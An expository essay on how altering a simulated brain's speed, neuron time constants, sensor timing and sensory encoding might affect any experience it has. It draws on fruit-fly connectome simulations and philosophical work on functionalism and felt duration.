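# How changing the speed and senses of a simulated brain might change its experience

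## Simulated brains and the points at which their perception can be changed

A simulated brain is a computer process that reproduces the activity of a brain's neurons and connections. The computer stores a few numbers for each neuron, chiefly its voltage, and repeatedly calculates how those numbers change as the neurons signal to one another. Researchers call a simulation a whole brain emulation when it is detailed enough to reproduce the causal workings, and so the behaviour, of one particular brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain, but simplified simulations of the fruit fly's brain exist.

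A simulated brain receives all its sensory input through software. Its designers set how fast the simulation runs, how often signals arrive from a camera or a virtual world, and which neurons those signals excite. Biology fixes most of these in a living animal, but people can edit them in a simulation. If a simulated brain had experience, would a minute seem longer to it if the computer ran faster? Would a new kind of signal produce a new kind of sensation, and could the simulated brain tell that anything had changed?

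"Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness. There is something it is like to taste sugar or wait for a bus, and philosophers call this the phenomenal character of the experience. No simulated brain is known to have experience in this sense, and there is serious disagreement about whether one could.

### Whether a simulation could have experience at all

The premise follows most directly from functionalism, the view that mental states, experience included, depend on how a system's states cause one another, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress, avoidance and complaint. A computer whose internal states stood in the same relations would be in pain too. (How finely the simulation has to match the brain is a further question, and functionalists differ on it.)

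Physicalism is the view that the mind is entirely physical. Many functionalists are physicalists, but Özkural (2014), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, starts from a strict version on which every mental state is identical to some physical state. Moving a mind from neurons to silicon replaces one set of physical events with another, so on this view the experience should change somehow, even if the computation stays the same. Özkural adds that running the simulation on a computer with shorter communication delays or a different physical layout might also change the experience somewhat.

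He also considers pan-experientialism, the view that every physical system has some experience, though only systems organised for cognition have minds. On this view, a simulated brain automatically has experience, and only the character of that experience is in doubt. Özkural expects the experience to keep its structure on a computer but to differ in its low-level "texture". He thinks pan-experientialism is the simplest theory that no experiment has refuted. This support is weaker than it sounds, because it is hard to think of an experiment that could refute the theory.

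In the standard argument for the functionalist answer, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with electronic parts that respond to every input just as the originals did. The person goes on talking and acting as before. If experience required biology, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed, and defenders of the argument find this very hard to believe. The roboticist Hans Moravec concluded that experience would stay the same, while the philosopher John Searle concluded that it would gradually disappear. The thought experiment doesn't settle the matter, but Searle's conclusion implies that a person could sincerely report experiences they no longer have.

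Searle objects that experience needs the right material, which he seems to think is the biochemistry of brains. A popular version of the objection is that simulated water makes nothing wet, so a simulated brain makes nothing conscious. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that this inference is invalid as it stands. Wetness depends on a substance, but if consciousness depends on a causal organisation, and the computer physically has that organisation, then the process can be conscious even though it is called a simulation. They require the computer's states to be real distinctions in the machine that affect how it responds when perturbed, not just states that an outside observer could match to a brain's. They do not claim that any present computer meets this standard. They conclude that anyone who denies experience to a simulation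 must explain what the simulation lacks.

Critics suggest that metabolism, electromagnetic fields and the chemistry of neurons could each matter to experience in a way that no digital computer reproduces. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has developed biological alternatives to the computational view. Anaesthetics and psychedelic drugs change experience by changing brain chemistry, but, as Özkural points out, nobody has established whether they do so only by altering the brain's computation or because the chemistry is itself part of the experience.

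Integrated information theory offers the most exact candidate for what a simulated brain might lack. Its proponents hold that consciousness depends on a physical system's intrinsic cause-effect power, roughly the degree to which its parts constrain one another's past and future states. In 2024, Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to an ordinary stored-program computer simulating a network of logic elements. By Kanai and Ma's summary, they argued that the computer could match the network's function completely but not its experience, because the physical causes and effects inside the processor are structured differently from those in the network. A functionalist can treat this result as a reason to reject the theory. If the theory is right, editing a simulated neuron on an ordinary computer only changes numbers in memory, and any experience the machine has would depend on the physical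 workings of the chip. This might not apply to hardware whose physical connections reproduced the brain's own.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat the dispute as being about which level of description experience depends on. They distinguish a system's behaviour, its computation, its intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as a living organism, and the organism together with its environment. A sufficiently accurate simulated brain would match a biological one in behaviour and computation but could differ from it at any of the other levels. Researchers have not agreed on which level matters.

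Expert opinion leans towards the premise that a simulated brain could have experiences. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will ever create one. Only 8 of the 66 who answered the second question put it below 50%. Respondents judged brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of experience, although they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems built by machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their recruiting probably over-represented people who already found digital minds plausible or important. The results are a reason to take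 the premise seriously, but they are not strong evidence that it is true.

### How a simulated brain runs

Brain simulations usually start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another). To run the map as a simulation, the programmer needs a rule for how each neuron responds to its input. Most simulations of this kind use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage rises as excitatory signals arrive and leaks back towards a resting value when they stop. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons it connects to, and its voltage resets.

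Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this rule for the whole brain of a fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*). For neuron $i$ the equations are

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T_{mbr}}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage, $V_{rest}$ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and $g_i$ is the input currently acting on it. The time constants $T_{mbr}$ and $\tau$ set how quickly the neuron's membrane and synapses respond and recover. $T_{mbr}$ is 20 milliseconds (ms) and $\tau$ is 5 ms. When an upstream neuron fires, the program waits 1.8 ms and then adds 0.275 mV to $g_i$ for each synapse between the two neurons, or subtracts it if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. The firing threshold is −45 mV, and after a spike the neuron cannot fire again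 for 2.2 ms.

A digital computer handles these equations by moving time forward in small steps. In the simplest method, a step of length $\Delta t$ looks like this:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \frac{\Delta t}{T_{mbr}}\left[g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})\right], \qquad g_i \leftarrow g_i\left(1 - \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\right)$$

When an excitatory neuron with 40 synapses onto a resting neuron fires, the resting neuron's input $g_i$ jumps to 40 × 0.275 = 11 mV. With a step of 0.1 ms (an illustrative choice), the voltage rises by 0.1/20 × 11 = 0.055 mV, to −51.945 mV, while $g_i$ decays to 10.78 mV. The program then checks whether the voltage has reached the threshold, does the same for every other neuron, and repeats the process for the next step. Without further input, this neuron's voltage would peak about 9 ms later, only 1.7 mV above rest, and then return to rest. Roughly 160 excitatory synapses would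 have to act at once to make it fire.

Simulated time is the time counted by the simulation's steps, so ten thousand steps of 0.1 ms make up one second of it. Wall-clock time, the time on a clock outside the simulation, doesn't appear in the equations. The speed factor, $k$, is the ratio of simulated time to wall-clock time. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second of a fly's response to sugar, so their $k$ was about 1/300.

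A brain simulated on its own receives no sensory input and controls no body, so designers connect it to a real or virtual world in a loop. A program called an encoder turns events in that world into activity in the simulated brain's sensory neurons. The brain model then runs forward for a short interval, and another program converts the activity of chosen output neurons into commands for a body, which may be a robot, a physics simulation or a character in a game. When the body moves, its surroundings look or taste different, and the encoder starts the next round.

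### The fruit fly as a working case

The fly is the best example of the loop in practice, because researchers have mapped its whole brain and published much of the software. Earlier models were far smaller. For example, the network in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* had 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses.

The 2024 model had no body. Shiu and colleagues drove the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons with random spikes at average rates between 10 and 200 per second and recorded which other neurons fired. One of these was MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis when a fly begins to feed. This response depended on the real wiring, since MN9 fired in every run with the correct connectome but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths. The model also unexpectedly implied that a class of taste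 neurons previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding. When the team used light to switch on those neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often.

Reports differ on this model's size and accuracy. It contained 127,400 neurons, which some accounts round down to "more than 125,000", while 140,000 is the approximate number in the full annotated map of the same fly's brain. The news site Futurism and Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* both give 95% accuracy for predicting motor behaviour. The paper's overall figure is 91%, across 164 predictions that the researchers could check by experiment. The 95% probably comes from one part of that work, a screen in which they activated 106 types of neuron and noted whether the proboscis lifted. The model was right about 101 of them, but only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so always predicting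 no lift would have scored 87%. Without the screen, the model's accuracy falls to 84%, which is more informative and still good for a model with a single adjustable parameter.

All of these tests concern which neurons respond or which movements follow, not timing at the scale that matters for perception. Shiu and colleagues caution that their model may reproduce precise dynamics poorly and that its absolute firing rates are probably wrong. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and left out neuropeptides and other slow chemical signals, direct electrical junctions between cells, and internal states such as hunger. They also set every neuron's resting activity to zero, so the simulated brain is silent without stimulation. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 neurons, fewer than one in 250.

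In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, connected this model to a virtual body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross announced it as a copy of a biological brain making a body move, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics model of a fly with 87 joints. When its legs or proboscis touch virtual food, the encoder activates the brain model's taste neurons. Virtual dust that collects on the fly activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. For sight, the team ran a separate published model of the fly's visual pathway and copied its activity into the matching neurons of the brain model. Eon Systems calls this activity "decorative" for now because it has little effect on what the fly does.

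To control the body, the program reads a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, along with MN9 for feeding. Two types of descending neuron steer, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming. They adjust controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate how flies walk, rather than moving the legs directly. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 ms of simulated time, which Eon Systems acknowledges may be too slow for some behaviours. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust builds up, then walks on and eats.

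The simulation largely lacks plasticity (the change in connections that underlies learning), hunger, arousal and hormones. The team chose by hand how strongly a given stimulus should drive a sensory neuron and how sharply a given descending neuron should turn the fly. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that wiring alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the code for the brain model was public but the new part, the link between brain and body, was not, so outsiders could not check that part when the company announced it. By the usual definition, this is a simulated brain with a body, but not yet a whole brain emulation.

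A larger map followed in September 2026, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, described the wiring of a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), gives the exact count as 166,691 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* puts the synaptic connections at over 125 million. The neuron count is higher than in the earlier map partly because it includes the nerve cord. Greg Jefferis, one of the project's leaders, told HHMI Janelia, the institute that ran it, that the map leads "from eyes to legs in one go". Because the map includes the cord, a simulation can in principle follow a signal all the way to the neurons that drive the muscles.

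Within days, programmers had connected simulations of this nervous system to video games. Alex Wormuth's version, which uses the shooting game *Doom*, is the best documented. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), the encoder extracts brightness and colour from each frame, then sends the brightness to 3,335 receptor neurons of types R1 to R6 and the colour to 811 of type R8. The program converts activity elsewhere in the network into turning, advancing or shooting. Wormuth also added some plasticity. Whenever the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* alters the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre.

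Infobae found no sign that the character survives, even after thousands of rounds. Wormuth has said that there is no evidence of learning and that an earlier version failed tests for a conditioned reflex. In Jessica Paquette's *Super Mario 64* version, Mario repeatedly took off and hit a wall. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, put a fly into *Minecraft*, where it flies, grooms and looks for food in response to events in the game. The simulation runs in real time ($k$ = 1) on a computer with eight or more processor cores. *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, explains that the connectome and handwritten rules together drive the behaviour.

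Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, was too generous in taking the demonstrations to show that a mapped brain can process arbitrary sensory data and produce functional decisions. Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not contain a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer who made the demonstration with *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had said that it was overtrained on one track and failed on others, which suggests that what the fly "sees" hardly affects what it does. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by the methods used to train artificial neural networks. Mineault argues that the fly's wiring is irrelevant in those cases, since the training could have produced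 the behaviour anyway. He regards a complete loop through an unaltered connectome as an unsolved research problem.

Mineault is equally firm that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the simulated brains are not conscious. Part of his case is that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not each synapse's strength or delay, or how the receiving neuron responds electrically. Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps with one global synaptic strength and the same set of constants for every neuron. For a functionalist, this counts heavily against any of these simulated flies having experience, because the causal relations in the model only roughly resemble those in the insect. A pan-experientialist would still grant some experience to the running computer, but would have no reason to think it resembles a fly's. On either view, the flies are useful here as examples of working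 simulations, but their behavior is not evidence about what a simulated brain would feel.

### Where designers can intervene

The machinery has six places where someone could change what or how a simulated brain perceives. They are easy to confuse because changes at several of them could be described as "speeding up perception".

- Hardware speed. A faster computer, or more processors, gets through the same steps in less wall-clock time and raises $k$. If the virtual world speeds up along with the brain, no number inside the simulation changes.

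- The integration step, $\Delta t$. Shortening it makes the arithmetic more accurate and costs more computing per simulated second, so on the same hardware $k$ falls. Lengthening it coarsens the timing of every spike, because two signals that fall within one step land at the same simulated instant. With the simple update rule above, a step longer than 10 ms (twice the synaptic time constant) makes the input term swing between positive and negative and grow without limit, and the simulation breaks down.

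- The time constants. Unlike faster hardware, shorter time constants change the brain's behaviour in simulated time: neurons respond and recover sooner relative to everything else in the simulation. Shiu and colleagues did not test their results against changes in the membrane time constant, the synaptic delay or the recovery period, on the grounds that such changes mostly raise or lower overall firing rates. That is reasonable when the question is which neurons take part in feeding. It leaves open what the changes would do to the timing of perception.

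- The sensor sampling rate, meaning how often the brain receives fresh input. For Eon's fly the interval is 15 ms. With steps of 0.1 ms the brain model would go through 150 updates on each reading from the body, and a touch that began and ended between two readings could go unregistered. Running the brain faster does nothing about this unless the sensors also deliver readings more often.

- The encoder. Wormuth's sends brightness to one set of receptors and colour to another. Another encoder could send the same frames to the taste neurons, and every equation in the brain would run exactly as before. Whether the result would be like seeing, like tasting or like neither is a question about sensory modalities, the kinds of sense, each with its own receptors, processing and character of experience.

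- The sensory circuits themselves. Designers could add neurons and connections for a sense that the original brain never had. Eon's team did something similar in engineering terms when it joined a separately built visual model to the brain model, although flies already have the pathway which that model reproduces.

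## Running the whole simulation faster or slower

In the simplest case, the simulated brain, its virtual body and the virtual world around them all change speed together, and no signal enters from outside. If engineers raise the speed factor $k$ from 1 to 10, a virtual sunset that took ten minutes on their clock now takes one, and the brain completes ten minutes of activity in that minute.

### Three things called clock speed

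People use "clock speed" for three quantities: the wall-clock time the computer takes over each step, the size of the integration step, and the time constants of the neurons. If the computer needs $w$ seconds of wall-clock time to calculate one step, and the step covers $\Delta t$ seconds of simulated time, then

$$k = \frac{\Delta t}{w}$$

The fly model runs at a $k$ of about 1/300, so each 0.1 ms step takes about 30 ms to compute. A computer 300 times faster would cut this time, $w$, to 0.1 ms, and the simulation would run in real time.

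Reducing $w$ leaves the simulation's sequence of states untouched. Let $s_n$ stand for everything in memory after $n$ steps, including every voltage, every connection strength and the position of every object in the virtual world. The program is a fixed rule $F$ that calculates each state from the one before:

$$s_{n+1} = F(s_n)$$

Since $w$ does not appear in $F$, a fast computer and a slow one that start from the same $s_0$ both calculate the same $s_1$, then the same $s_2$, and so on to the end. In practice, the program must not consult the computer's own clock, and any random numbers must come from the same starting seed. Parallel processors must also add numbers in the same order, because rounding can otherwise change the last digit. (Lowering the clock rate of one chip, rather than swapping in another, mostly avoids the worry that different hardware would change the texture of experience.)

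Engineers could also raise $k$ by lengthening $\Delta t$, but this changes the computed values. Suppose a synaptic input starts at 11 mV and decays with a time constant of 5 ms. After 1 ms of simulated time, the exact value is 9.01 mV. Ten steps of 0.1 ms give 8.99 mV, while a single step of 1 ms gives 8.80 mV. An error of this size can change whether a neuron near its threshold fires.

Changing the time constants doesn't alter $k$, and its effect in simulated time depends on whether the designer changes all of them or only some.

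### Scaling all the time constants, or only one

The fly model's equations, with the time constants moved to the left, are

$$T_{mbr}\frac{dv}{dt} = g - (v - V_{rest}), \qquad \tau\frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

Suppose a designer multiplies both time constants by the same number $a$, along with the delay between neurons, the recovery period after a spike and the arrival time of every outside input. Define a new time variable $s = t/a$. Then $\frac{d}{dt} = \frac{1}{a}\frac{d}{ds}$, and the factors of $a$ cancel:

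$$aT_{mbr}\frac{dv}{dt} = T_{mbr}\frac{dv}{ds} = g - (v - V_{rest}), \qquad a\tau\frac{dg}{dt} = \tau\frac{dg}{ds} = -g$$

These are the original equations with $s$ in place of $t$, so $v_{new}(t) = v_{old}(t/a)$. With $a$ = 1/2, every spike comes in half the simulated time, in the same order and with the same proportions between the gaps. If the designer also halves $\Delta t$, the ratios $\Delta t/T_{mbr}$ and $\Delta t/\tau$ don't change, and the computer calculates exactly the same voltages. Except for the time labels, a brain with 10 ms membranes running at half speed is the same calculation as a brain with 20 ms membranes running at full speed.

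The scaling has to cover everything that involves time, including learning rates and the physics of the virtual world. For example, gravity must be four times as strong for a virtual body to fall the same distance in half the simulated time.

Scaling the membrane constant alone gives a different result. Suppose many excitatory synapses act on a resting neuron at the same instant. Solving the equations with Shiu and colleagues' constants gives these firing times, in simulated time after the signals arrive:

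| Change | 200 synapses | 120 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| None ($T_{mbr}$ = 20 ms, $\tau$ = 5 ms) | 4.3 ms | does not fire |
| All time constants halved | 2.1 ms | does not fire |
| Only $T_{mbr}$ halved | 1.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

Halving only the membrane time constant makes the voltage rise faster while the input still fades at its old rate. The neuron then fires after about 102 simultaneous synaptic inputs instead of about 160. Neurons that used to stay silent now fire, and their spikes affect other neurons. The brain is carrying out a different computation, so the arguments below don't apply to this change.

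### The argument that experience stays the same

Computational functionalists hold that the causal organisation that matters to experience is a computation. Uniformly speeding up or slowing down a simulation doesn't change which states it goes through or how each state causes the next. If experience depends on nothing else, as computational functionalists believe, it must be the same at any speed.

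In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) illustrates the argument with a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record all her neural activity from birth, and after her death engineers use the recordings to simulate her whole nervous system. They run the simulation at several speeds, so that one run finishes within an hour and another takes decades. If the computation determines the experience, every run feels the same from the inside as Simone's original life.

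The engineers would have to recalculate Simone's brain activity, not just replay a recording of it. According to Kanai and Ma, a machine implements a computation only if its physical states make the right transitions across the whole range of inputs and disturbances, not just in one recorded run. A slow computer can meet this condition as well as a fast one. If someone altered a simulated neuron halfway through, the later states would change in the same way at either speed.

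Simone's memories and reports would match too. Suppose she waits three simulated minutes for a kettle, and a friend in the virtual world asks how long the wait seemed. Her answer depends on the state of her simulated brain, so she gives the same one at $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 100. Her judged duration, how long she believes the wait lasted, must therefore be the same. Her felt duration, how long the wait seems in the experience itself, is the same only if functionalism is true. She also wouldn't say that time was dragging or flying. As Mogensen points out, people say such things when time seems to pass abnormally, and someone whose brain always runs at high speed would find that rate normal.

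*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* uses the same reasoning. It describes a mind and its surroundings stored in one computer's memory and updated perhaps 10,000 times per second of wall-clock time. Even if the simulation runs slower than real time, this makes no difference from the mind's perspective, because its environment slows down too.

Defenders of the argument sometimes also appeal to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Its definition specifies the order of its configurations but not how long any of them lasts. If the mind is a computation of this kind, elapsed time should not affect its character.

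### Whether timing belongs to the computation

Some philosophers think computational theories of mind are flawed because Turing machines leave out time. In 1995, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port wrote that an adequate account of cognition must describe "not merely what processes occur but how those processes unfold in time" (quoted by Mogensen). They preferred dynamical models, which use equations to describe continuous change, and thought that adding timing to a model that has none was futile.

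A simulated brain largely meets Van Gelder and Port's demand. It uses a dynamical model with time constants in milliseconds, and it calculates which neurons fire and when. But the time in its equations is simulated time. Van Gelder and Port were writing about minds whose activity takes place in real time, so their argument doesn't establish whether simulated or real time matters when the two differ.

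Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini replied that timing can supplement a computational model. A researcher first specifies what the brain computes and then adds how long each operation takes. This is a good defence of computational psychology, since a model with timings can predict how quickly people respond, but it doesn't settle whether a faster machine would have the same experience. It could if the added durations only describe how human brains happen to carry out the computation, but it might not if they are part of the organisation on which experience depends.

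Ritchie and Klein (2023), in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that for some tasks timing is part of the computation. Their example is *Pac-Man* on the Atari 2600 games console. The console had no dedicated memory for the picture, and its graphics chip drew the right half of the background as a mirror image of the left. To show a maze with some of the dots eaten, the program had to change the chip's settings while the television's electron beam was partway across the screen. The beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds, so a change made too early or too late would spoil the picture. A program that produced the right values at the wrong moments would not have been computing the game correctly. Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain has similar deadlines, because it has to control a body in a moving world.

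Their argument has less force when everything in the simulation changes speed together. The Atari's deadlines came from the television. If the console and the television both ran ten times slower, the beam would take 636 microseconds per line, the processor would have ten times as long to prepare each line, and the picture would be correct. Only a human player, who had not slowed down, would find the game hard to play. Similarly, a simulated brain meets its virtual deadlines at any $k$ if its body and world change speed by the same factor.

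Ritchie and Klein could also be read more strictly, because they say that real-time computing depends on the absolute time of operations. They consider the objection that a deadline can become part of the problem, so that the machine computes not just an answer $A$ but the pair $(A, T)$, where $T$ is the time at which the answer is due. They reply that this doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers the answer at $T$. A closed simulation doesn't seem to compute in real time in this strict sense, because its deadlines are only numbers in a program, and the hardware never has to produce anything at a particular moment. If experience required strict real-time computing, the closed simulation would have no experience even at $k$ = 1. Ritchie and Klein make no claim about consciousness, and neither reading of their argument implies that changing $k$ would change the experience.

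Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, conclude that giving physical time a role would break the letter of some definitions of computational functionalism but not its spirit. Functionalists could adopt a richer idea of a computational process that includes timing. They compare a computer running an algorithm with the same algorithm written out along a wall. The wall preserves the order of the states only in space, and they think it is an importantly different computational process. That seems right, but it shows only that the states must follow one another in time, not that they must do so at any particular rate. A slow computer still goes through them one after another.

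Mogensen complains that the appeal to Turing machines "fetishizes" a well-known limitation of abstract models. Conscious experience happens in time, so a model that leaves time out is presumably incomplete. This is a good objection to any argument that rests on the Turing machine alone. It is a weaker objection to the argument from identical states, memories and reports, which doesn't depend on that model. Mogensen himself is arguing against the further conclusion that all the simulated Simones are equally well off, and in setting up the example he allows that their lives feel alike.

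He also mentions the controversial "mirroring" principle, under which wall-clock time would matter directly. It holds that an experience that represents a temporal property must have that property itself, so hearing a tone as lasting one second requires an experience that lasts one second. At $k$ = 10, the simulated brain would finish responding to the tone in a tenth of a second of wall-clock time. If the principle applies to wall-clock time, the brain could not hear the tone as lasting one second, although it would sincerely report that it did. A defender could avoid this result by requiring experiences to mirror only the order and proportions of events, which a uniform change of speed preserves.

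Mogensen gives another example against inferring that two experiences are the same because the subject could never tell them apart. In it, a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and an otherwise identical mind feels it for two. Each moment $t$ of the shorter pain corresponds to moment $2t$ of the longer one. Neither mind could ever tell the corresponding moments apart, yet one pain lasts twice as long. Two experiences can therefore match moment by moment without being alike in every respect.

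The functionalist can reply that the steps of a fast run and a slow run of the same digital simulation can be matched one to one. The steps of two pains lasting one and two simulated seconds can't be matched this way, because with steps of 0.1 ms the first pain has 10,000 steps and the second has 20,000. This reply helps only if steps are the right thing to match, and Mogensen would not grant that, particularly when the question is how much pain there is.

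### Pauses and very slow clocks

Slowing a computer far enough amounts to stopping it. Campero and colleagues quote two puzzles about stopping from Derek Shiller, one of their co-authors. In one, somebody pauses a computation midway through an experience and leaves it paused for a thousand years. Does the experience stretch over that time, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause?

Suppose the simulated brain is hearing a chord that lasts one simulated second, which the computer calculates in 10,000 steps. Engineers stop the computer after step 5,000, and its memory keeps every voltage and synaptic input. When they restart it a thousand years later, the computer calculates step 5,001 from those numbers and gets the same result as it would have without the pause. After the chord ends, the brain remembers it as an ordinary chord.

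Whether a simulated brain feels anything while its computer is paused depends on what experience consists in. *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) describes functionalism as identifying experiences with patterns of state changes. A paused computer goes through no such changes, so on this view nobody feels anything during the pause, and the experience continues when the computer restarts. Someone who thinks that being in the right state is enough would have to accept that a simulation paused for a thousand years halfway through hearing a chord experiences half a chord for all that time. They would also have to accept that a copy of that state on a disk in a drawer has the same experience, which is a good reason to reject their view.

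A third possibility is that experience needs unbroken physical activity, so the pause splits the chord and perhaps nobody hears it as one chord. Anyone who holds this view must say how long a pause can be before it disrupts experience. Ordinary computers interrupt a program many times a second to work on other things, and the fly model took about 30 ms of wall-clock time to simulate 0.1 ms. There may be a limit, but neither Mogensen nor Ritchie and Klein propose one, and it is hard to see why a slightly longer pause would disrupt experience when a shorter one didn't.

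Engineers could also run the steps of another simulated brain during the pauses. Clusters of graphics processors already interweave the computations for many chatbot replies in a similar way, as Shiller (2025) discusses in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. He describes two coherent positions, that such a cluster could contain many interwoven minds and that it could contain at most one, and finds no clear way to choose between them. If pauses do no harm, two simulated brains that take turns on one computer should each have their own experience. If experience belongs to the continuous activity of the machine, it is unclear whose experience the machine would have.

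Shiller's other puzzle is about a computer whose clock ticks once every thousand years. Even if each tick completed a whole 0.1 ms step for every neuron, one simulated second would take ten million years, and $k$ would be about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. Shiller asks whether such a system's experiences would be periodic, occurring with each tick and vanishing in between. This seems unlikely, because 0.1 ms is far too short for a brain to register a chord, and typical voltages barely change in that time. An experience would have to depend on thousands of steps together, so it could not fit inside one tick. A functionalist should instead say that the experience belongs to the whole sequence, which takes a fraction of a second in a living brain and millions of years in this computer.

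Many people find that conclusion absurd, and some treat the absurdity as evidence against functionalism. In Vasco's *The pen and paper argument*, a person works through a supposedly conscious algorithm by hand, however many years that takes. If the computation is enough for experience, working through it on paper should produce the same experience as running it on a computer. Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, presents a related argument as a theorem that a brain that works by classical physics has no greater ability to produce experience than writing out a certain sequence of digits. Salom takes this as a reason to look to quantum mechanics, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to identify the step that fails.

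Slowness is probably not the main reason these cases seem absurd, because it would still seem strange for the pages to have an experience if the person wrote a billion times faster. A more relevant difference may be that the numbers on the page do nothing until someone reads them, whereas the stored voltages in a slow computer feed directly into the next update. But this difference doesn't settle the question, because changing a number on the page would also change what the person wrote next. A consistent functionalist must either accept that the person and the paper together could have the experience or add a condition on how a system carries out its computation.

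In the forum version of *Implementational Considerations*, Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen brain and produces another frozen brain in the state that a living one would have reached next. The machine then takes in the new brain and repeats the process. The series goes through the right states in the right order, but no brain in it does anything itself. Shiller thinks we should take seriously the possibility that the series has no unified experience, or no experience at all, even if functionalism is true. He extends the worry to computers that keep moving parts of a program to different places in memory. His doubts concern how the machine produces each state, so they would apply even if it kept pace with a living brain.

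### Whether any observation could decide

The speed of a closed simulation cannot be detected from inside it. If the simulated brain counted its virtual heartbeats against a virtual watch, it would get the same number at $k$ = 100 and $k$ = 1/100. It would also give the same answers to a psychologist simulated in the same virtual world. If the brain has experience and speed alters it, the brain could never notice, remember or report the difference. Speed might still alter experience, but no experiment of this kind could provide evidence that it does.

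Human experiments don't offer a direct test either, because nobody can slow down a person together with their body and surroundings. Travel on a fast spacecraft wouldn't provide one, even though relativity makes everything aboard run slow by clocks on Earth. The relevant duration is proper time, the time that an ideal clock travelling with the subject would measure, and nothing aboard slows down by that clock. Mogensen uses proper time to define how long an experience objectively lasts.

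Evidence about brains could still be indirectly relevant to the question. Campero and colleagues describe Johnjoe McFadden's theory that the brain's electromagnetic field unifies conscious experience, and McFadden has predicted that conventional computers will never be conscious. If experiments on living brains favoured his theory over computational ones, identical states in a computer's memory would no longer be a reason to expect identical experience, or any experience, at any speed.

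## Changing the speed of the brain relative to its body and surroundings

Engineers could also speed up the simulated brain but not the world it perceives. For example, the brain might run at $k$ = 10 while a camera, a microphone and a robot body connect it to an ordinary room. Unlike a speed change that the brain shares with its world, this changes the computation, because outside events arrive at different points in simulated time.

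An outside interval of $t$ seconds fills $kt$ simulated seconds, and anything that repeats $f$ times per outside second repeats $f/k$ times per simulated second:

| In the room | In simulated time at $k$ = 10 | In simulated time at $k$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An event lasting 1 second | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| A 440 Hz tone | 44 cycles per second | 4,400 cycles per second |
| A camera taking 60 frames per second | 6 frames per second | 600 frames per second |
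| A 200 ms delay between commanding a limb and sensing it move | 2 seconds | 20 ms |
| A 30 ms delay for sound to travel 10 metres | 300 ms | 3 ms |

At $k$ = 10, the brain gets the same inputs as it would at $k$ = 1 in a room where everything, including its body, was ten times slower. It would go through the same states in both cases, so it would say the room was slow and judge a one-second event to have lasted about ten seconds. If functionalism is true, it would also experience the room in slow motion.

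If a simulated brain runs ten times faster than normal, a mug knocked off a table one metre high still takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor, but that is 4.5 seconds in simulated time. The brain would have plenty of time to decide to catch the mug, but its robot arm would seem very slow too. Slow-motion film is only a partial comparison, because a viewer's own hands still move at normal speed. Measured in simulated time, every acceleration in the room is 100 times smaller, because acceleration is distance divided by time squared.

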